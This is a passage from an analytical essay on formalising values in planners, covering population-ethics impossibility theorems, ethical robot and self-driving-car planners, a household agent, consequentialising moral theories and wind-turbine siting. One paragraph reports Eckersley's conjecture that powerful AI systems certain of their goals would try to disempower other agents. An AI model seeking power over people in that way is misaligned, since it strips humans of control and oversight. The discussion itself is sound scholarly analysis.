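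Another option is to drop the third condition. Some voting systems give each option points according to its place on each ballot, so adding or removing a third option can change the order of the other two. People who want to stop anyone manipulating the agenda may find that hard to accept.

### Arrhenius and societies of different sizes

Some problems remain even when welfare can be compared between people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of impossibility results about populations of different sizes. Eckersley summarises two of them in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019).

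The two most obvious objectives, total and average welfare, both have ugly consequences. Maximising total welfare implies that 200 billion people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, are better than a billion people with a welfare of 100. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising average welfare avoids it but can imply that adding one tortured person is better than adding a million people who are nearly as well off as everyone else. If a million people have a welfare of 10, adding a million more at 9 lowers the average to 9.5, while adding one tortured person at −100 barely changes it.

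Arrhenius showed that no cleverer formula can satisfy everyone's intuitions. The simpler of the two theorems uses four conditions, which all seem reasonable:

- **Quality.** Some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition.** Raising the welfare of everyone who exists and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
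- **Inequality aversion.** For any group of well-off people, there is some larger group of badly off people such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be equal, at any level above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

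Suppose each member of the population described by the quality condition has a welfare of 100. Dominance addition implies that raising them to 101 and adding a very large number of people at 1 is at least as good as leaving the population unchanged. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion implies that it would be at least as good for everyone to have 2. Egalitarian dominance implies that it would be better still for everyone to have 3. A huge population at 3 is therefore better than the original one at 100, which contradicts the quality condition.

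The argument requires a ranking complete enough to make each comparison, transitivity to link the comparisons, and populations of different sizes. A defender of the AI Economist can refuse to compare populations of different sizes, because the same four or ten agents exist under every tax policy. This is a good defence of the simulation but a weaker one for a real treasury, because child benefits and housing taxes may affect how many children people have, and any tax that changes when couples meet or have children changes who is born.

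In population ethics, a defender can reject one of the four conditions. Some philosophers give up the quality condition and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these choices into a powerful system while people disagree so widely about them.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a single, certain utility function. The argument rests on Arrhenius's impossibility theorems, not on Arrow's, whose constraints Eckersley thinks may not apply to AI systems. It also applies to objectives learned from people, such as the weights in the kidney surveys, because a complete ranking must break at least one of Arrhenius's conditions, whoever supplied the data.

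The first alternative is a partial order, which lets a system leave some pairs unranked. Leaving only one pair unranked does not work, because if the three steps from the population at 100 to the one at 3 all hold, transitivity implies that the population at 3 is better. Eckersley proves that a system must leave at least two pairs in such a cycle unranked.

The second alternative gives each comparison a probability, so a system might be 70% confident that one population is better than another. Every complete ranking contradicts at least one step in the cycle, so the steps' probabilities of being contradicted must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of n steps, at least one step must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more of being contradicted, which is 25% for four steps.

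Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended goals would nearly always try to disempower other agents, while systems that are uncertain of their goals would do so only to agents that threatened a wide range of goals. Neither conjecture follows from the theorems, and even if a system were unsure which of several goals was right, power could help it achieve all of them.

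Deciding what an uncertain system should do is harder. Eckersley suggests that it could ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but accepts that none of these is ideal. The person would face the same conflicting intuitions. A defender of utility functions can also reply that any rule for acting under uncertainty has to favour some outcomes over others.

For every pair of the three tax policies, the three welfare functions give conflicting rankings, so a system that ranked one policy above another only when all three functions did could not rank any of them. Suppose instead that the system gives a 40% probability to the utilitarian function, with welfare equal to income, and 30% to each of the others. No tax is then the policy most likely to be best, at 40%. But the moderate tax has a 60% chance of being better than no tax and a 70% chance of being better than the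 heavy tax, so a rule that compared the policies in pairs would choose it. One of Eckersley's suggested rules is to choose the option most likely to be best if its lead is large enough, and otherwise to ask for supervision. Under this rule, the system would choose no tax if the required lead were 5 percentage points and ask for supervision if it were 20.

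## Robots and vehicles that plan under moral rules

The tax planners combined everything their designers cared about into one score. People more often state moral demands as rules, such as "never endanger a patient", and expect some rules to override others. Designers of robots and self-driving cars have tried to build such rules and priorities into planners with priority orders and limits on risk, though they keep returning to weighted sums.

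### Values that a plan satisfies or violates

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write each value as a formula in temporal logic, which adds terms for time to ordinary logic. If p is a statement about the world, G p means p is true at every moment from now on, and F p means p is true at some moment. The rule "never annoy anyone" becomes G(not annoyed). The language also has terms for "next" and "until", so it can express a rule such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather.

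Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys the person. Every action has a known result, so a plan determines the whole sequence of events, and a program can check which formulas are true for that sequence. Suppose the robot has only two values, G(not annoyed) and F(at the destination and not delayed), and three candidate plans.

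| Plan | Never annoys anyone | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ask, then move on | Yes | No |
| Sound the horn, then move on | No | Yes |
| Ask, sound the horn, then move on | No | No |

No plan satisfies both values, a situation that Grandi and colleagues call a moral conflict. They offer two rules for comparing plans. Under the qualitative rule, a plan is better than another if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. Asking alone and sounding the horn alone each rank above doing both, but the rule doesn't rank them against each other. The quantitative rule counts satisfied values, so those two plans tie with one each, and doing both comes last with none.

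When there are several levels of priority, it matters whether two plans are tied or unranked, because a lower level counts only in a tie. Suppose the two values share the top level, and a lower level contains "never leave a door open", which only the horn plan satisfies. Under the quantitative rule, the plans tie on the top level, so the lower level breaks the tie and the robot sounds the horn. Under the qualitative rule, the plans satisfy different values on the top level, so they stay unranked and the program doesn't check the lower level.

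The qualitative rule therefore treats values on the same level as incommensurable, while the quantitative rule treats them as equally important. The result of counting also depends on how the designer words the values. Adding "never startle anyone" to the top level would put asking ahead by two to one, though the new value describes nearly the same harm as the old one.

If the two values are on separate levels, both rules agree, and the higher value decides. Grandi and colleagues keep the robot's goals separate from its values and use a setting called the "degree of morality" to determine where the goals rank among the values. Avoiding danger ranks first and avoiding annoyance second. Normally the goals rank last, so the robot asks. For an urgent delivery, an operator can move the goals up to second place, and the robot sounds the horn. Near an operating theatre the horn is dangerous, so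 the robot asks even if the delivery is urgent. Grandi and colleagues advise against any setting that ranks the goals above safety.

This approach makes decisions easy to explain, because whenever one plan beats another, a particular value or set of values accounts for it. Comparing two plans is also fast, but finding out whether a better one exists is as hard as classical planning, for which no known method is fast in every case. A robot may therefore have to accept a good plan instead of the best one. Grandi and colleagues had not tried the system on a robot, and they acknowledge that it is less suited to values that come in degrees. For example, a delivery that is a second late violates the formula as much as one that is an hour late.

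### Sharing out risk on the road

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) describes a planner that controls how much risk each road user bears. Risk comes in degrees, and a car forbidden to take any risk of a collision could not drive. The planner generates many possible trajectories, estimates every road user's risk on each, starts along the best one and then plans again.

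Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. A neural network predicts where other road users are likely to go, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from US crash records, with separate models for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. The main input is how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is

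Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. If the harm to the cyclist is 0.5 and the chance of the collision is 1%, the cyclist's risk is 0.005. The model deliberately ignores age and gender.

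The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It must not choose a trajectory above this limit if one below it is available, so the car may stay behind a group of cyclists when overtaking would be too dangerous. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises the risk cost, so the car still has a plan where a strict constraint would leave it without one.

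Among acceptable trajectories, the planner minimises the sum of costs for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk cost is itself a weighted sum based on four principles:

- Overall risk should be low. This term is the average risk across all road users.
- Risks should be equal. This term is the average gap between the risks of any two road users.
- The worst possible outcome should be as mild as possible. This term is the greatest harm that any collision could cause, however unlikely. The planner can raise it to a power, which shrinks it, because it ignores how small the probabilities usually are.
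- People who create danger should bear more of it. This term discounts the risk of those who, for example, break traffic rules, though never by the full 100%.

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their tests, but equal weights can favour a trajectory that is worse for everyone involved. Suppose one trajectory gives the car's passenger a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a cyclist a risk of 4 in 1,000, while another gives each of them a risk of 5 in 1,000. The greatest possible harm is the same on both and nobody is at fault, so the trajectories differ only in their average risk and in the gap between the two people's risks. In thousandths, the first has an average of 2.5 and a gap of 3, for a risk cost of 5.5. The second has an average of 5 and no gap, for a lower risk cost of 5.

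Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. At equal weights, and for any number of road users, adding risk to the safest person lowers the cost even if nobody else benefits, as long as that person remains the safest. This formula therefore gives the safest person a negative weight, whereas the tax simulation's product of equality and income gave the richest person zero weight. A designer can avoid the problem by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk. The costs for comfort and progress may also steer the car away from trajectories that add risk in this way.

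In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the choice of principles. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the critics object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because they think no single one is enough, and they leave the final weights to a future social consensus. But that consensus would settle the conflicts only if people understood what the weights do, and few would guess that equal weights can reward extra danger.

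### What happened in the simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

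The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one did, but it significantly lowered the risks to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car, with a benefit that outweighs the added risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks because a collision hurts them more.

The simulated accidents are weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The ethical planner clearly lowers the risk it calculates, but it is less clear that it prevents injuries. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the tests because the simulated traffic didn't react to the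 car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A driver who has the car in their blind spot can't predict its movements as well as it can predict theirs. Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner estimates how well each other road user can predict the car's movements, and uses this to calculate the risk of each possible collision from both sides. It can then minimise the car's risk, the other road users' risk, or the average of the two.

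In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising average risk instead of only the car's own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. In one merging scenario, the planner that minimised average risk took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict the car and waited for a wider one when they could not.

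Some reduction was to be expected, since the planner minimised the same quantity that the researchers measured. It is more informative that the reduction had only a small downside for the car. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict what self-driving cars will do are still at an early stage.

### A household agent with seven values

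*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, a system for a simulated household agent. Unlike a self-driving car, which has a destination, this agent has no assigned task and must choose its own goals. Its designers assign a weight between 0 and 1 to each of seven values: physical security, a secure environment, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship of the home, and enrichment, which means making everyday activities more meaningful.

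The list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. Because the agent lives alone, Zhang and colleagues dropped power, tradition and universalism, and merged care for others and rule-following into a single value, stewardship. ValuePlanner therefore tests whether an agent can act on given preferences, but it involves hardly any of the moral conflict that comes from living with other people.

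The language model GPT-4.1 reads a description of the home and the weights, and proposes a list of goals, such as a clean table or a full cup. The same model then acts as a critic and challenges the list over several rounds. A classical planner works out the actions for each goal, and if it finds none, the language model revises the goal. Zhang and colleagues treat such a failure as proof that the goal is unreachable, but the planner stops after 15 seconds, so it may have run out of time.

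A more advanced language model scores the agent's behaviour from 0 to 10 on each value, giving less credit for repetition. The total is the weighted sum of these scores.

The researchers tested ValuePlanner in ten scenarios, combining five sets of weights with two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. Its average total was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other methods and 7.6 for the worst, ReAct, which plans one step at a time. ValuePlanner also used about 16 types of action, while no other method averaged more than 11.

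But ValuePlanner did not follow its assigned priorities any more closely than ReAct did. When a language model tried to infer the weights from each agent's behaviour, agreement with the true ranking was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.81 for ReAct, where 1 is perfect. ValuePlanner's higher total therefore seems to come from doing more valuable things overall, not from better matching its actions to its priorities.

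Four rounds of criticism raised the total from 12.4 to 17.1. Letting the agent revise its remaining goals as it went lowered the total from 18.3 to 17.1, but also reduced failed actions from 5.1% to 3.0%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the revisions made behaviour more coherent in ways the total doesn't measure, which implies that the total is an incomplete proxy.

They also checked the scoring against people's judgements. Thirteen participants compared pairs of runs, and their choices correlated strongly with the model's scores. In a second study, people who watched 16 runs guessed the ranking of the agent's values better than chance. The results are reassuring for ordinary household behaviour, but the studies were small and did not test whether the scores would still match people's judgements under much heavier optimisation.

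### Elegant principles can be monstrous

Zhang and colleagues chose the values themselves. In 2018 the computer scientists Ventura and Gates proposed treating an AI system's behaviour as the product of a creative system and using an ethical theory as the aesthetic for evaluating it. They found the choice of theory problematic, and suggested that a system might also invent its own ethical principles, though something would then have to evaluate those principles.

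Brown and Ventura, in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity* (2022), consider whether measures of elegance could help a system find ethical principles. One is logical depth, which is high when the short programs that produce an object take a long time to run. A legal code with high logical depth might pack a great deal of reasoning into a few principles. But no program can calculate logical depth in general, and elegant principles can be unjust. A system trained on the case law of a slave-owning society could condense it into concise, sophisticated principles that still allowed slavery. A property code that reversed every verdict of an existing one would be just as elegant. Brown and Ventura conclude that a search for elegant principles also needs ethical standards such as fairness, which someone still has to supply.

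### Can every moral view be maximised?

An ethical theory can serve as an evaluation function only if it can be expressed as one. Utilitarianism already has that form, as a version of consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Theories based on duties or rights look different because they forbid some acts even when those acts would have better results.

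Many philosophers think the difference is superficial. To "consequentialise" a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same verdicts as the theory. James Dreier described the method in 1993. If a theory forbids breaking promises, one can count a broken promise as a bad outcome and, if the prohibition is absolute, give avoiding that outcome strict priority over everything else. Numbers can't always represent such a priority, but a planner can still apply it. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that the method works for any plausible theory.

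Some writers take this as an argument for consequentialism. The post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* argues that consequentialists can account for rights and duties, but theories of rights and duties can't account for the importance of consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows that the rewriting also works in the other direction. A follower of Kant who thinks right acts are those that respect humanity could add that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, which would produce a Kantian theory with utilitarian verdicts. Being able to rewrite one theory in another's terms is therefore poor evidence about which is correct.

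### One broken promise or two

The encyclopedia gives an example that Dreier's simple recipe can't handle. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. Many people think he should keep his promise, other things being equal. If each broken promise loses 1 point, Abe loses 2 points by keeping his promise and 1 by breaking it, so a system that maximises the score would break it. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't help, because he would then lose 2,000 or 1,000. Giving promises strict priority over other goals doesn't help either, since two broken promises are still worse than one.

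The usual solution, which Portmore and the economist Amartya Sen both favour, is to give each person a separate ranking. Abe's might deduct 10 points for each promise he breaks and 1 for each that someone else breaks. He then loses 2 points if he keeps his promise, for the two that others break, and 10 if he breaks it. Under this ranking, Abe would still break one promise today to stop himself breaking two tomorrow. Anyone who objects to that would need a ranking that also changes over time.

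The philosopher Campbell Brown argues that this solution gives up on maximising the good. In *Consequentialize This* (2011), he defines consequentialism as the claim that a single complete ranking of outcomes determines what is right for everyone. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions, and that familiar theories violate each of them.

One condition is that what is right depends on the available outcomes, not on who is choosing. Brown's example is about killing one person to prevent two killings, but the argument also works for promises. Suppose that in one outcome only Abe breaks a promise, and in another only Bert and Carl do. If everyone must avoid breaking their own promises, Abe ought to choose the second outcome and Bert, faced with the same two, ought to choose the first, but no single ranking can put each outcome above the other. Brown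 admits that it may be unrealistic to suppose that two people could ever face exactly the same outcomes, and someone who denies that they could can avoid this conflict.

Brown also considers ranking pairs of outcomes and people in a single list, which would include both "Abe's promises kept, for Abe" and "Bert's promises kept, for Bert". But nobody has to choose between an outcome for Abe and an outcome for Bert, so the relative positions of their entries don't affect what anyone should do. Many different lists therefore lead to the same verdicts, and none of them is *the* good. Brown concludes that such a theory gives each person something different to maximise.

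An engineer might not mind, since each robot can have its own objective function. The question becomes harder if one program controls a whole fleet. Suppose it can keep two robots' promises only by having a third break one. If the program is a single agent, all the promises are its own, and a rule to minimise its own breaches would have it break the one promise to keep the others. If each robot is a separate agent, the program has three objective functions that may conflict and no ranking among them.

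Brown's next condition is that at least one option is always permissible. A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights breaks this condition if every option in some situation violates a right. A program that picks the highest-scoring plan from a finite list always finds one, so its choice alone can't indicate that every plan is wrong. Grandi and colleagues' separate test for moral conflict could help, because it can alert a person when the robot's best plan still violates a value.

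The last condition is that if one option is right and another is wrong in the same choice, the second is never right in any choice that includes the first. Brown's example of a theory that breaks this condition permits any option with at least 80% of the highest available welfare. If the options have welfare of 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If an option of 60 replaces the 120, the threshold falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both permissible. A ranking would have to put 100 above 80 in the first case and tie them in the second. A programmer can easily write this rule, but not by maximising a fixed score for each outcome.

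Some philosophers consequentialise for a more practical reason. Seth Lazar, whom the encyclopedia quotes, does it to apply decision theory to duties when the facts are uncertain. Planners for cars and robots face the same problem. But a ranking that reproduces a theory's verdicts when outcomes are certain doesn't determine how bad a 1% chance of breaking a promise is. If promises have strict priority, even a tiny increase in the chance of a breach outweighs every other benefit, and the robot is as stuck as the car that may never risk a collision. A finite penalty lets the robot act, but then a large enough benefit justifies even a certain breach. A maximum acceptable risk avoids both results, but someone has to choose the maximum, and Geisslinger and colleagues left theirs for society to decide.

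## Siting wind turbines by cost, scenic beauty and regional equality

A national plan for wind turbines distributes them among thousands of towns and villages, much as Geisslinger's planner distributed risk among people on the same road, and it also changes how the countryside looks. Visual impact is one of the main reasons people oppose wind farms near their homes, so a plan based only on cost may include sites where nobody can get permission to build. Researchers in Britain and Germany have therefore added scenic beauty to the calculation, and a German model also includes a rule about fairness between municipalities.

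### Rating the scenery of a whole country

The British scores come from Scenic-Or-Not, a website where visitors rate random photographs from 1 (not scenic) to 10 (very scenic). In *Scenicness assessment of onshore wind sites with geotagged photographs*, McKenna, Weinand and colleagues used 1,536,054 ratings of 212,212 photographs, which cover nearly 95% of the square kilometres in Great Britain, and called the average rating "scenicness". One photograph shows little of a square kilometre, and the weather or the photographer's skill can affect its rating. But the photographs come from a project that tries to represent every square fairly, and earlier studies found that people rate photographs much as they rate the places themselves. The ratings reflect more than greenery, since a castle or a viaduct can raise them.

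For Germany, Michael Roth and colleagues collected fewer ratings and used a statistical model to extend them to the whole country. About 3,500 people rated a selection from 822 photographs from 1 to 9 in answer to the question "How beautiful do you find this landscape?", producing some 45,000 ratings. The model predicts scenicness from 17 measurable features, such as road density and how much of the view is water. Like Birkhoff's formula, it scores beauty from features anyone can check, but the ratings determine how much each feature counts. It explains about 64% of the variance in perceived scenicness. Weinand, McKenna and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the trilemma of cost-efficiency, landscape impact and regional equality*, used these scores to site turbines. They acknowledge that the model leaves out personal influences such as attachment to a place.

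The people who rated the German photographs were unusually well educated. About 87% had a school-leaving certificate that qualifies them for higher education, compared with 34% of the population, and older people were underrepresented. Weinand and colleagues reply that under German law, landscapes are often judged by the standard of an educated, open-minded average observer. That standard may suit a court, but people without such certificates will also see the turbines. Their stronger reply is that studies find broad agreement about scenery between individuals and even between cultures.

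A less obvious problem is that the model uses wind turbine density as a feature, and turbines lower the scenicness score, so a district that already has turbines looks like a better place for more. Weinand and colleagues found that existing German turbines stand on land with an average scenicness of 4.25, compared with 5.0 for the whole country, and took this as a sign that beauty had influenced where developers built. Some of that difference may exist because the turbines themselves lowered the score.

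### What British planners decided

McKenna and colleagues compared scenicness with the outcomes of 1,324 British planning applications for wind farms from 2001 to 2017, of which 756 succeeded. For each extra point of scenicness, the odds of approval were about 22% lower, after allowing for the year, the size of the project and the distance to airports, national parks and other protected areas. The odds are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal, so an application with the average 57% chance of approval would have about a 51% chance on land one point more scenic. The paper's conclusion reports a 6% fall for a 1% rise in scenicness, but its regression implies a fall of about six percentage points for a one-point rise.

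The researchers also looked at 1,558 applications for solar farms and found no significant link with scenicness. If planners resisted every kind of building in beautiful places, they should have refused solar farms there more often too. The difference between wind and solar suggests that the height and visibility of turbines matter, though the data don't record why planners refused any particular project.

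Britain could act on this preference by banning turbines from the most scenic tenth of its land. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a ban would remove 17% to 18% of the electricity that onshore wind could generate. The loss is much larger than a tenth partly because many of Britain's most scenic places are also its windiest. They also estimate that the cost of each extra unit of electricity would rise by 8%, or by 26% if the cost of connecting turbines to the grid is included.

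A ban would also be much stricter than past planning decisions. Britain's largest onshore wind farms, including the 539-megawatt Whitelee, all stand within the most scenic tenth, and the photographs used to score those sites were taken before the turbines were built. Planners refuse more applications in such places but still approve some. A follow-up by McKenna, Petrovic and colleagues, *Exploring the implications of landscape visual impact of renewable technologies*, estimated that Britain's whole power system could cost up to 14.2% more in 2050 if the public is highly sensitive to visual impact than if it is not.

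### A siting model for Germany

Weinand and colleagues started with about 160,000 places in Germany where a turbine could technically stand and removed those too close to existing turbines. Germany already had about 55 gigawatts (GW) of onshore wind capacity, and the researchers asked where another 50 GW should go by 2050. Their program chooses the set of sites with the lowest value of

sum over all sites of b × (w_c × C + w_s × S + w_l × L)

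The terms are as follows:

- b is 1 if the plan puts a turbine on the site and 0 if it does not. The program can change nothing else.
- C is the levelised cost of the turbine's electricity, which is its lifetime cost divided by the electricity it generates.
- S is the scenicness of the site, from 1 to 9.
- L is the length of cable from the site to the nearest transformer. Cables are expensive, and they may cross scenic land themselves.
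- w_c, w_s and w_l are the weights on the three criteria.

Every turbine adds to this total, so minimising it with no other constraint would mean building nothing. A capacity constraint therefore requires the chosen turbines to supply at least the extra 50 GW. The model can also cap total cost, total scenicness and total cable length. The researchers traced the Pareto front between two criteria by tightening the limit on one in steps of 10% and minimising the other at each step. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can find a balanced plan such as plan D in the district example.

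The equality rule gives each municipality a minimum capacity in proportion to its population. For a town with 0.01% of Germany's population, or about 8,000 people, the share of the 105 gigawatts planned for 2050 is 10.5 megawatts (MW). If the town already has 4 MW, the plan must add at least 6.5 MW. If there isn't enough room, the requirement drops to whatever fits.

Weinand and colleagues measured the equality of each finished plan as one minus the Gini index of turbine capacity per inhabitant. The index depends on the differences between every pair of municipalities, so it can't be a simple sum over sites like the other criteria. They therefore made equality a constraint instead of a fourth term, and said that future studies should look for a better approach.

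### Why equality cost more than beauty

| What the plan minimises | Equality rule | Cost (euro cents per kWh) | Scenicness | Cable per turbine (km) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No | 4.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 7.5% |
| Scenicness | No | 5.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.1% |
| Cable length | No | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 9.2% |
| All three | No | 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 7.3% |
| Cost | Yes | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 20.5% |
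| Scenicness | Yes | 7.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 20.5% |
| All three | Yes | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 20.5% |

Costs, scenicness and cable lengths are averages for the new turbines. Minimising scenicness instead of cost makes the electricity only 13% more expensive, and about 60% of the sites are the same in both plans. Adding the equality rule to the cheapest plan makes electricity 49% more expensive and moves turbines to more scenic land. The equal plan also generates 11% less electricity from the same capacity, so it would need more turbines to match the cheapest plan's output.

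The main reason is Germany's geography. The north is windy and has mostly low to medium scenicness, while much of the hillier south is beautiful but less windy. Minimising cost and avoiding scenic sites therefore both put turbines in the north. The equality rule puts them wherever people live, including Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg in the south, where new turbines generate less and spoil better views.

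Protecting scenic beauty is therefore cheap in Germany because of where the wind blows, and the result doesn't carry over to Britain or even hold throughout Germany. In Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, the new turbines have an average scenicness of 8.7 in the plan that minimises cost and 2.9 in the plan that minimises scenicness, so the choice of plan matters a great deal there.

Regional equality also has a practical benefit that the cost figures leave out. Germany's grid can't always carry northern wind power to where people need it, and in 2019 operators discarded more than 5 terawatt-hours. A law therefore called for putting 15% to 20% of new turbines in the south. The south's share would be about half under the equality rule, but below the current 10% in most of the plans without it.

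The cost is high partly because the rule is so strict. It applies in full to about 11,000 municipalities, and the researchers did not test a looser version. Aden and Kies (2026), in *Spatial equity and decentralization trade-offs in deep decarbonization*, tested several looser versions in a model that divides Europe's electricity system into 37 zones. Each zone's share of renewable capacity must be between 1/K and K times its share of electricity demand. At K = 1, the two shares must be equal. At K = 7, a zone with 2% of demand could have between 0.3% and 14% of the capacity.

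In a system without carbon emissions, the strict version raised total costs by 18.1% and almost eliminated the differences between zones in capacity per unit of demand. The version with K = 7 raised costs by only 1.6% and reduced those differences by 76%. Aden and Kies measured the differences by the standard deviation, which a few extreme zones can dominate, and a loose limit mainly affects those zones. People in a zone with a seventh of its proportional share might not consider the system 76% fairer. Even so, the result suggests that a planner could remove the worst concentrations of turbines at a small fraction of the added cost of exact equality.

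### Equal shares of what?

Even under the equality rule, the German plans reach an equality of only 20.5%, because existing turbines stay where they are and many municipalities have little or no room for new ones. The figure also depends on the size of the regions compared. For counties instead of municipalities, the equality of the existing turbines is about 25% rather than 6%, and the achievable maximum is about 43%.

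Population is only one possible basis for a fair share. Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024), in *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs*, set out seven principles for dividing power plants between countries, including population, land area, electricity demand, ability to pay and past carbon emissions. A country with few people and a lot of land would have a small share by population and a large one by land area. Vågerö and colleagues also count minimising cost as a principle of justice, because a planner who considers only total cost assumes that its distribution is unimportant or that someone else will correct it.

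In *Spatial distributive justice has many faces*, Lehmann, Gawel and colleagues (2024) calculated Gini indices for Germany's wind and solar plants and got results from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on which of several definitions of justice they used. They object to the common practice of using one definition at a time.

Counting turbines may also be a poor way to measure the burden on local people. Vallapurackal and Lehmann (2026), in *Spatial distribution of local burdens from onshore wind energy deployment in Germany*, estimated how much nearby turbines lower the value of homes. Across German districts, these losses had almost no correlation with the number of turbines. Urban districts have fewer turbines than rural ones but a larger share of the losses, because each turbine has more homes near it and those homes are more expensive. Measuring the burden by house prices is also biased, because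 a spoiled view counts as worse when the people looking at it are richer.

Sharing turbines by population can also increase the number of people who live near one. *Historic drivers of onshore wind power siting and inevitable future trade-offs* (Weinand, Naber and colleagues, 2022) examines 180 scenarios for Europe. The most equal plans put turbines in more densely populated regions, while the plans with the fewest neighbours concentrated them in sparsely populated parts of Spain and the Nordic countries. An equality score doesn't account for whether people see turbines as a benefit or a burden. Someone who thinks of them as a source of jobs and income may welcome the equal plans, while someone who thinks of them mainly as a nuisance could reasonably prefer to put them where hardly anyone lives and compensate the few who do.

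### Adding up scenic ratings

The German model adds up the scenicness of the chosen sites, so the choice between plans depends on how far apart the ratings are as well as their order. Suppose a planner has to place two turbines. One plan uses sites rated 1 and 8, for a total of 9. The other uses two sites rated 5, for a total of 10. The first plan is better under the model because its total is lower.

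| Plan | Ratings | Sum of ratings | Sum of squared ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain site and one beautiful site | 1 and 8 | 9 | 65 |
| Two average sites | 5 and 5 | 10 | 50 |

If the planner squares the ratings before adding them, the second plan ranks higher. Squaring keeps the sites in the same order, and nothing in a rating scale rules it out. The survey had no question about whether spoiling one very beautiful landscape is worse than spoiling two average ones. The choice between the two plans depends on the answer, but the formula adds the ratings without squaring them.

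The scale's zero point also affects how plans rank, because plans with the same capacity can have different numbers of turbines. Three 5 MW turbines on sites rated 8 have a total of 24. Five 3 MW turbines on sites rated 5 supply the same 15 MW and have a total of 25, so the first plan ranks higher because its total is lower. If the survey had used a scale from 0 to 8, each rating would be one point lower, the totals would be 21 and 20, and the second plan would rank higher.

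The cost term has a similar problem, since the formula adds up prices per unit of electricity regardless of how much each turbine generates. Three large turbines at 8 cents, which total 24, would score better than five small ones at 5 cents, which total 25. Such reversals may be rare when most candidate turbines are similar in size. A planner could avoid them by multiplying each turbine's price by its output, but scenicness has no equally obvious correction.

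Defenders of scenic ratings have long known that raw averages are questionable. *Forest Scenic Beauty*, a US Forest Service page from the Rocky Mountain Research Station, states that researchers can quantify relative scenic beauty if they question the public carefully and use "theoretically based scaling" of the responses. *Scaling of Ratings* (Brown, 1990) compares several scaling methods, each with its own assumptions about how people arrive at a rating. One method, based on the work of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, estimates the spacing between rating categories from how much people's ratings of the same scene vary. If its assumptions hold, equal steps on the resulting scale represent equal differences in perceived beauty, so the values can no longer be squared without distorting those differences.

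This is a good answer to the complaint that the spacing of the ratings is arbitrary. But it has the same limitation as the kidney weights, which measured how widely people agreed rather than how strongly they felt. A scale of perceived beauty doesn't show how bad it would be to put a turbine in each place. People might think a turbine hardly matters on an average hillside but is intolerable in a valley they find only slightly more beautiful. Conjoint measurement, in which people compare whole plans like the two in the table, would be more direct.

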